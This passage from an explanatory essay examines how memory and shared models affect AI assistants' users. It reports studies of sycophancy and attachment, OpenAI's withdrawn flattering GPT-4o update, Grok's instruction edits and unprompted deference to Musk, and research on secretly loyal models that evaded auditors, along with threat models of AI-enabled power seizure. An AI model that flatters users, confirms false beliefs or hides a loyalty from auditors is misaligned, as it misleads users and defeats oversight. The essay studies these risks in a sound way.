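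Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because a model without memories can't bring them up in the wrong place. But the models also became more sycophantic. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to false statements, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and about 40 with it.

The memory systems returned personal details even for unrelated questions, and the models gave those details more than twice as much weight as the question itself, after adjusting for length. *PersistBench* (2026) suggests that memory strengthens a tendency towards sycophancy that models already have. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in five models, but about 30% of their answers still failed the test.

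### False claims and political perspectives

If Nadia insists that blood-pressure tablets never cause dizziness and her assistant agrees, it has confirmed something false. If she asks about the proposed driving charge and the assistant mainly discusses how it would affect people who work nights, everything it says may be true. It has adopted her perspective, which could be what she wanted. But she may hear less and less of the case for the charge, and checking individual facts wouldn't reveal this.

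To measure political tailoring separately, Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a possible policy on each of ten American political topics, and students rated how closely the answers matched their own views. Including a student's conversations in the input made no clear difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately, the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when it could infer nothing. Unlike flattering advice, which needed little knowledge of the user, political tailoring depended on inferring the user's views correctly. A longer record of conversations could therefore increase the tailoring, though a two-week study can't show how much.

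### Can a model that knows its user correct her better?

Personalisation can also help a model disagree with its user. If Nadia blames her dizziness on poor sleep, an assistant with no record of her might accept that. One whose records show that she started new tablets the same week has good reason to question her explanation, and can point to the tablets when it tells her why.

There is some evidence that models do this. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models questions with or without a description of an invented user. The descriptions generally made the answers more comforting and more hesitant. They also made the models more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. A longer debate test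 used only one model, which gave up its position more often when its opponent's arguments drew on supposed personal experience.

Kelley and Riedl tested models on moral conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, and found that the answers became more comforting but the models assigned blame just as readily. They did not tell the models to personalise their answers, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. If so, providers could reduce some of the sycophancy by changing how they tell a model to use its memory. The results for GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 also suggest that models can receive personal information without agreeing much more with the user.

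The experiments by Bensal and colleagues offer weaker support. When the user had been right in the earlier conversation, Mem0's notes led a model that was initially wrong to the correct answer in 87% of moral cases and 38% of science cases. The user was correcting the model in these cases, but the same process passes on whatever the user believes, so it helps only when she is right.

Bensal and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy while keeping the benefits of memory. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions cut the sycophancy rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly reduced its recall of facts. Replacing the notes with a summary of what both the user and the assistant had said cut the rate to 12.8% and raised recall from 73.6% to 75.7%. This is the best evidence here that a model can remember a user and still resist her mistakes, although the team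 tested only one memory system.

Other attempts have been less successful. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model used them. The methods that most reduced excessive personalisation often made the model worse at using memories it needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out a user's profile when a question calls for factual correction, but the software would have to recognise such questions in advance. It would also have to recognise when the profile contains a fact needed for the correction, such as the record of Nadia's new tablets.

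## Do people come to depend on models that know them?

People can use an assistant often, or grow fond of it, without depending on it. Suppose Nadia now talks to her assistant most evenings. Although she uses it frequently, she might be able to give it up without much trouble. She might also become attached to it, growing fond of it and feeling sad when a conversation ends. She might defer to it, accepting its judgement without using her own. And she might stop ringing the friend she used to ask for advice. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, someone can be attached to a chatbot and ignore its advice.

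If people become dependent on a model, the cause could be what it knows about them, how often they use it, or how warmly it behaves. These tend to occur together, since the people who talk to an assistant most also give it the most information about themselves. To separate their effects, researchers have to randomly vary one and hold the others constant.

### Does memory bring people closer to a model?

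To test the effects of memory, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Tailored to you*, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions. The survey chatbot received a description of the person, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from their answers to a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and hobbies.

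After each session, participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot by choosing one of seven pictures, in which circles representing them and the chatbot overlapped to different degrees. Closeness rose by about 0.15 of a step per session, at about the same rate in every group. The averages over the five days were 4.16 for the control group, 4.18 for the memory group and 4.22 for the survey group, and those differences could easily be due to chance. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as clearly more tailored to them, but the personalisation didn't make them feel closer.

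Participants also found their conversations more intimate as the days passed, again with no difference between groups. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers had a model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts that people disclosed. The count grew faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 per session against 0.16 in the control group. If that held up, it would matter, because a model with a memory would add to its record of the user faster. But the researchers ran many exploratory tests without correcting for the number of tests, so a few should look significant by chance. The memory group also averaged more disclosures overall, 3.34 against 3.04, though the difference fell just short of significance.

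A longer trial had a similar result on closeness. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, with instructions to use them. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, this group gave an average of 83.6 out of 100, and the other group gave 33.0. Memory didn't change how likeable or engaging people found the chatbot, or their emotional and social health, and it made little difference to most other outcomes. It did move people about 3 points out of 100 towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and it made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious to them.

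Memory may add little because a friendly model can seem personalised without it. Among participants whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warmer version rated it 13.2 points more personalised.

These two trials are the best evidence on whether memory causes attachment, and they suggest that it adds little during the first few weeks. They could have missed a small effect. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations reliably, and finished with about 330. The records also held only a summary of four short conversations on set topics, far less than a year of Nadia's worries and the contents of her inbox.

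### The effect of a warm manner

Kirk and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner, with much clearer results. They used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a vector v to make Meta's Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with the user, and added it to the activations a at one layer:

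a′ = a + λv

The chatbot joked, expressed emotions and showed an interest in the user's life when λ was positive, and was formal and impersonal when λ was negative. Each participant got one of five settings between −1 and 1. The researchers chose this method over written instructions partly because users can get a model to ignore its instructions. They also scored 100 existing models, and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.28.

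In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, and those with a warm chatbot scored 6.04 points higher on average. At the end of the month, they also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start.

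The comparison was with chatbots that the researchers had deliberately made cold, so making an ordinary assistant slightly warmer would probably have a smaller effect. Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than in the warmest version, which put some people off. Sadness rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and some paid work. The loss of pay can't explain the gap between the warm and cold versions, because everyone faced it.

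Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. This means that their ratings of wanting and liking moved in opposite directions over a month, which is far from a diagnosis of addiction. A month with a warm chatbot brought no measurable benefit to people's emotional or social health, although they felt slightly better straight after a conversation.

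The topic of conversation also affected reliance. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional subjects and half discussed British politics. The emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points, while warmth raised it by 2.71. Reliance here meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it had said. Some of the difference between topics may arise because people seldom need to act on a debate about government policy.

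The model's sycophancy score also rose with its warmth, from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest, in separate tests that covered a slightly wider range of settings. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

### Does heavy use make people dependent?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who spent more time with it each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people lonely, because the researchers didn't decide how long anyone spent on it, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, but something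 that happened during the study, such as a break-up, could still have made someone both lonelier and a heavier user.

The researchers randomised how people talked to ChatGPT (by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive one) and the kind of subject they discussed. The team's preregistered questions, listed in the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern these two factors. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, although this difference faded among heavy users. People who were given a personal topic to discuss each day were a little lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics.

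That last result may not conflict with the rise in reliance that Kirk and colleagues found with emotional subjects, because the two trials compared different things. Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with free conversation, which could itself be personal, and their scale measured how distressed people felt without the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. The differences were tiny, at 0.06 of a point on a five-point scale. Average dependence was low across the sample, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week, and the typical participant spent only about five minutes a day on ChatGPT. The trial had no group without a chatbot and didn't vary what ChatGPT knew about its users, so it can't show whether memory encourages heavy use.

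Kirk and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that repetition matters. They ran a parallel study in which 1,506 people used the chatbot for only one session. A month later, using a warm chatbot had no clear effect on how much these people wanted AI companionship. At the end of each study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In the four-week study, 44% did, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. The researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, but both groups came from the same pool of volunteers.

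*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI companions, describes how reliance can build up as participants tell the chatbot about a problem, receive support and come back with the next one. Over several conversations, one man discussed his changing relationship with a girl he liked, and he came to rely on the chatbot for guidance about her. Another participant was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". From this participant's account, loneliness seems to have led to heavy use.

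### Do people accept advice more readily from a model that knows them?

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether participants would defer to an AI assistant. After the fifth session, they asked participants to list up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip. Participants believed they would earn ten cents for each use that would work and a $2 bonus if all of them did. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from the assistant. Half were sensible, such as resetting a router, and the researchers considered the other half impossible, such as slicing bread.

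The researchers had decided in advance to measure over-reliance by the number of impossible suggestions people copied, and they found no difference between the groups. In an exploratory comparison, the memory group accepted on average about half a suggestion more of the ten sensible ones than the control group did. That seems to pose little danger, since copying a good suggestion was the right thing to do. The test was also imperfect, because one of the "impossible" uses was to replace a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can do.

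Participants also said each day whether they would act on the chatbot's advice. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to do so than the control group, by 0.34 points (memory) and 0.39 points (survey) on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got to know it. That could be true of the survey group, but on the first day the memory chatbot had no memories to draw on. It did have instructions for personalising its answers, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may explain the difference. The same problem affects every comparison between the memory and control groups, because the two chatbots differed in their instructions as well as in the information they had about users.

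Willingness to follow advice rose in all groups over the five days, and fastest in the survey group, which had nearly caught up by the end. So people became readier to take the chatbot's advice as they used it, whether or not it knew them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people had one 20-minute conversation with an AI and later reported having followed its advice on health, careers and relationships. Following advice isn't necessarily deference, since Nadia would be wise to ring her doctor if the assistant told her to.

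### Do people turn away from friends and family?

A flattering chatbot could make other people's help seem less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. A control group used no chatbot, while the other participants discussed a personal matter with one every other day. One version of the chatbot agreed with participants and supported their views, a neutral version set out several perspectives, and a third challenged the participants.

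The researchers asked people how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from those close to them. Most still preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the agreeable chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the agreeable chatbot also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a difference of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

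Their satisfaction with real-world company was also slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, though this was an exploratory measure. Three weeks of flattery changed where people felt inclined to take their problems, but they didn't spend less time with other people. These shifts are small, but they could grow over a longer period or fade as the novelty wears off.

The chatbots kept no memory between sessions, yet people still felt better understood as the weeks went by. A shorter experiment suggests how this change might begin. After a single talk with the agreeable chatbot, people expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked it through enough. If Nadia's assistant tells her that she was right about the quarrel with her sister, she may see less reason to ring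 her sister.

When 500 people tried all three chatbot styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to praise its advice as objective.

Akbulut and colleagues found a related change in their five-day trial. People in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for personal advice, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The researchers explain this by saying that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels like a machine, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so competes with people. But comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot recalled nothing, so memory can't explain the fall there.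 The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so we can't be sure that talking to an AI caused the fall.

### Signs of deference in 1.5 million conversations

Trials with paid volunteers include few people in a crisis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the team used the company's Clio tool to have models rate the conversations.

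The ratings covered what the paper calls *disempowerment potential*, which can take three forms. A conversation might leave the user with false beliefs about reality, for example because the model confirms a delusion. The user might hand moral judgements over to the model. Or the user might let it make decisions or write messages that ought to express the user's own values. The ratings for each form had four levels, from none to severe.

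Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the model might distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common when people discussed personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

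These rates measure the potential for harm, not actual harm. Suppose Nadia asks Claude to write a difficult message to her sister and sends it unchanged. A classifier could reasonably flag a risk that the message doesn't express what Nadia feels. But if it expresses exactly what she wanted to say and couldn't put into words, she has lost nothing. Sharma and colleagues compare this with visiting a doctor, who has the power to mislead a patient about their health but may well act in the patient's interest.

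The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, because people who regret following advice seldom come back to tell the chatbot. But errors in the model's ratings could make the figures too high or too low. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. When something occurs in one conversation in 1,300, wrongly flagging even a very small share of the other conversations can account for much of the total.

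A rare event can still happen often on a large service. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

At Claude's rate, that would be 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The number of people could be smaller, since a few users in serious trouble might account for many of the conversations. Other companies' models may have quite different rates, because they behave differently and attract different users.

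User ratings would do little to reveal the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were lower when users showed regret over something they had done, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. This fits the earlier evidence that training on approval can teach a model to flatter. However, users chose whether to give a rating, and they rated whole conversations rather than alternative answers to the same question.

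The study can't settle whether memory makes people dependent, because it examined each conversation separately, while dependence develops over many, and it didn't compare users with and without memory. It does show that attachment can lead people to create memory. Some people who treated Claude as a romantic partner were already attached when they wrote their own "memory files", with names, anniversaries and a shared history, to keep the same companion from one conversation to the next. If a survey found that people with long records were more attached to their assistants, the finding could reflect cases like these.

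### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Some users were distraught. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." Users protested in what became known as #Keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users, but in early 2026 the company announced that it would end developers' access that February. Supporters described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute therapist, and its successors as cold.

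Many of the protesters had other complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found attachment, such as a sense of companionship, in 402 of 1,482 posts (27%). Only 93 expressed both attachment and practical dependence on the model. Other users were angry that OpenAI had disrupted their work without warning, or that paying customers couldn't choose their model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Users' experiences with GPT-4o accounted for 15%, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

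The posts are strong evidence that some people were deeply attached to GPT-4o. But the 27% is a share of protest posts, and we can't use it to estimate what share of ChatGPT's users felt the same way, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to join a protest, and one unhappy user can write dozens of posts.

The protests also suggest that people were attached to something other than the service's memory of them. ChatGPT stores memories with a user's account, not with a particular model, so replacing GPT-4o didn't erase them. The Japanese user who cried all morning wrote that the previous model had "felt warmer".

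## What happens when one change reaches every user's model?

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, people with very different records complained about the same change in manner, because the same new model was answering all of them. Users share the base model, its updates and the *system prompt*, which is the set of standing instructions that software gives the model before each conversation.

If one of these shared parts tilts answers towards one side of a question, it can do so in millions of conversations with people who never meet. The result is a *common bias*, where many users' models give answers that lean the same way.

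### Why a common bias doesn't average out

Suppose a million people each discuss the city's driving charge with an assistant, and each conversation moves the person's opinion by some amount on a 100-point scale, for or against. Let σ² be the variance of these influences and ρ the correlation between any two of them. The average of N influences then has this variance:

Var(average) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

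The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by N². The correlation ρ describes how the influences would vary together across the versions of the model the provider might have released.

If every conversation errs independently, ρ is zero. Let σ be 5 points. One person comes away 8 points more hostile to the charge and another 6 points friendlier, but these errors nearly cancel, and the average has a standard deviation of only 5/√1,000,000 = 0.005 points. Now suppose that 4% of the variance comes from something all the conversations share, so that ρ is 0.04:

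| Number of users | Standard deviation of the average, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation of the average, ρ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 points | 1.0 point |

With a million users, the small correlation makes the typical error of the average 200 times as large as it would be if users' errors were uncorrelated. A billion users would barely reduce that error, because only the second term in the brackets shrinks as N grows. The formula covers a tilt that could have gone either way. If a provider deliberately pushed everyone one point against the charge, the push would shift the mean rather than add to the variance, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

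Nadia could hardly notice the tilt herself, because in her conversation the standard deviation of the shared part is 1 point and that of everything else is about 4.9.

Using several models helps if their biases are unrelated. If the million people were divided evenly among four such models, the standard deviation would fall from 1 point to about half a point. Real models are probably less independent, since their developers train them on much of the same public text.

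Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, objects to central influence even when it is well meant. A "nudge" steers people through defaults or wording while leaving their options open. Koralus argues that AI systems nudging people on a huge scale could stop them from learning separately and adapting, which he considers essential to finding the truth. His argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. He also notes that systematic effects of wording are hard to find, and cites a reanalysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results.

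### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that it soon withdrew, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI gave a fuller account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, which favours answers that score well on several reward signals. Which answers it favours depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on a signal based on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, with 7.4 against 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 7.2 against 6.8.

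These scores are invented, but OpenAI describes something similar. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

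OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI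 rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

So in less than a week, one company changed the manner of a service used by hundreds of millions of people and then changed it back. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. Central control spread the fault quickly, but it also let the company repair it quickly.

OpenAI repaired the fault quickly because it was easy to see. Users can recognise absurd praise, but they would be much less likely to complain about answers that leaned slightly against the driving charge, and those who already opposed the charge might give such answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI's accounts describe how the model behaved but don't measure what users came to believe, so they can't show that the update changed public opinion.

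### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network, X. Several changes in its behaviour in 2025 came from edits to its instructions, which take effect without any training.

In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed it after users pointed it out, which they could do because the company let them read the prompt.

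On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. It stopped within a few hours. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, and promised further checks.

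Other changes to Grok matched the wishes of its owner, Elon Musk. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would fix the answer by morning. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's new instructions in July were to assume that some information from the media was biased.

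To test how such edits had changed Grok's politics, the New York Times asked it 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An owner can therefore push a model's answers in a chosen direction, but not always precisely.

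In the worst episode, a code update late on 7 July restored instructions that xAI had meant to retire, and Grok went on to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI tried different versions of the instructions to find the lines responsible. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo whatever was already in a discussion, including hate speech. A shared instruction can therefore affect users very differently, since someone in a friendly discussion might have noticed nothing wrong.

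The explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a rogue employee or old code. But outsiders saw Grok's answers change, and the episodes are good evidence that a few lines of text, sometimes added by one person, can alter a chatbot for all its users within hours. The New York Times tested Grok's answers, but nobody measured whether they changed readers' opinions, and a reader who finds an answer ridiculous may not be influenced by it.

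### What a one-point shift could mean in an election

Suppose 40 million voters use the same assistant, and a common bias leads one in a hundred of them to support a different candidate:

40,000,000 × 0.01 = 400,000

That is 400,000 people, but several things would reduce the number. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded when they followed people up months later. Voters would keep using the assistant during the campaign, so suppose half of the effect survives until polling day. Suppose that newspapers, relatives and rival campaigns halve it again, and that a quarter of the remaining people resist because they notice the slant or distrust an AI on politics:

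400,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 75,000

If only 15% of the effect survived, which is roughly what those experiments found, the result would be 22,500. These discounts are guesses, and they overlap because rival sources are probably one reason effects fade.

The weakest assumption is the one-point shift. Persuasion experiments usually measure agreement on a scale, and a voter who moves from 70 to 71 in favour of a candidate still votes the same way. An average shift of one point could therefore change far fewer than one vote in a hundred. Most people also know more about the main candidates than about the policies in these experiments, which should make their opinions of the candidates harder to change.

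Each person who switches between two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so 75,000 switches would change it by 150,000. Spread across a large country, those switches would matter only in a close contest, such as the 2000 US presidential election, which George W. Bush won because he carried Florida by 537 votes.

### Facebook's voting experiment

An experiment on Facebook, published in 2012, is a rare case where researchers measured how a message to tens of millions of people affected their behaviour. They randomised reminders to vote among 61 million users on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, and matched about 6 million of them to public voting records. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) restates the findings that the message led about 60,000 more people to vote and that another 280,000 voted because a close friend had received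 it.

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Most users saw a banner with a reminder and a button for telling friends they had voted, and could see in their feed which friends had used it. A small control group saw neither. Turnout was 74.08% in the first group and 73.91% in the control group. After the researchers took account of who had voted in 2010, the difference was 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.44.

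They had matched 14.5 million of the people who got both treatments to voting records that covered about 40% of the country's registered voters. Scaling up gives

14,500,000 × 0.0024 / 0.40 = 87,000

which they rounded to 90,000 extra voters. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead gives anything from about 11,000 to 160,000. They estimated that a further 180,000 people voted because of close friends who had seen the banner. If a biased assistant's influence spread between friends in the same way, a count of its users would miss many of the people affected.

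The comparison is mostly a reason for caution about the election example. The direct effect was a quarter of the one-point shift assumed there, and getting a willing citizen to the polls is probably easier than changing which candidate they support. Jones and colleagues also expected reminders to work less well in a presidential election, when campaigns are already contacting everyone. Their estimate was smaller than the one from 2010, but the difference could be due to chance.

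Facebook reminded people of all parties to vote. A company that reminded only likely supporters of one party could affect the result without changing anyone's mind, and it could often identify those supporters from its assistant's records. It could measure the reminder's effect as Facebook did, by withholding it from a small random group.

### Where a common bias comes from

A bias shared by every user's model can be accidental, as when OpenAI combined changes that each looked harmless, or when xAI brought back old instructions. Nobody has a reason to hide an accident from the company's own staff, so the staff may find it once they look.

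A provider can also bias its models deliberately. Musk promised publicly to fix an answer, and users could argue with that. A provider could order the same kind of change without announcing it, and would then have good reason to call the bias a mistake if anyone found out.

An insider can plant a bias without the company's approval, which is how xAI described the May change. The February edit is harder to classify because the employee acted without permission but apparently believed the company would want it.

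Lastly, a bias can originate with the model. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk, before answering some politically sensitive questions, apparently without being instructed to. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said it hadn't intended this and that the behaviour came from information the model had about its own origins.

People who see only the answers often can't tell which of the four causes led to an answer that favours Musk. The evidence that would show which, such as training data and records of who changed what, is usually inside the company.

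### Could an AI system be secretly loyal to someone?

In a 2025 report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson and colleagues warned that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems. A model has a *secret loyalty* if someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, the "principal", without telling its users, operators or auditors. Grok's tendency to consult Musk's views doesn't meet this definition if xAI's explanation is correct, because nobody intended it. The February instruction served Musk's interests, but it was in a prompt that users could read.

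*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) argues that market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with open loyalties, such as a bias written into a company's published rules, but that secret ones require technical defences. Lamerton and Roger have already trained small examples by adapting open Qwen models to favour a principal under narrow conditions. Auditors who could only question the models couldn't tell them from ordinary ones, and asking the models directly about the loyalty never exposed it.

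These were demonstrations, and no provider is publicly known to have trained a secret loyalty into an assistant. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) argues that to cause catastrophic harm, such as a coup, a model would have to learn the intended loyalty, hide it, and be capable enough and widely enough used to act on it. The author worries most about executives at AI companies and states with agents inside those companies. A secretly loyal model that helped train its successors could pass the loyalty on to them, so the attacker might need to intervene only once.

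Each step could fail. Training can have unintended effects, as when researchers trained models to write insecure code and the models began praising violence and the enslavement of humans. Side effects like these would expose a loyalty, although the experiments with narrow loyalties found no such effects. Later training could also erase the loyalty unless the attacker made it resistant to change.

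According to the same post, a deliberately corrupted model may be easier to defend against than one that develops bad goals by accident. Defenders can test for favouritism towards a list of likely principals, perhaps 25 important ones, or up to about 2,000 if the list includes every insider with the necessary access. An attacker is also unlikely to corrupt every company's models at once, so models from different companies could check one another. That defence would weaken if one company got far ahead of the rest, which the author thinks is more likely than not.

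*Secretly Loyal AIs* argues that an attacker would have gained nothing valuable by corrupting Claude 4 Opus, a model from 2025, because it wasn't intelligent enough. That may be true for an attacker planning a coup, but it is less convincing for one trying to influence opinion. Even the Grok of 2025 could give slanted answers, and a model doesn't need to scheme to slant its answers modestly. The case for taking secret loyalties seriously is therefore simpler for mass persuasion than for coups, though the likely harm is also smaller and, as the election example suggests, uncertain.

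### The same aim in different words

Personalisation could make a shared bias harder to see. Suppose someone wants an assistant to turn people against the driving charge. It tells Nadia that few buses run when her shift ends, tells a shopkeeper about lost customers, and tells a retired engineer that the cameras will be expensive. All three statements could be true. If these users compared their conversations, they would find different arguments and might conclude that each had received independent advice.

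The ρ in the formula measures whether the influences point the same way, regardless of their wording. To find the bias, an auditor would have to compare which side the arguments favour across many users, including people with opposite interests. Tests without user records could miss it, just as standard tests missed the targeted misbehaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, thinks something like this may happen without anyone directing it. In Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), she suggests that a chatbot leads people with similar personalities and histories towards similar conclusions, while each feels they have made a personal discovery. She compares them to marbles that start in different places on a hillside and roll into the same basin. The users then post their conclusions online, where developers collect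 them to train later models. This could narrow people's thinking further.

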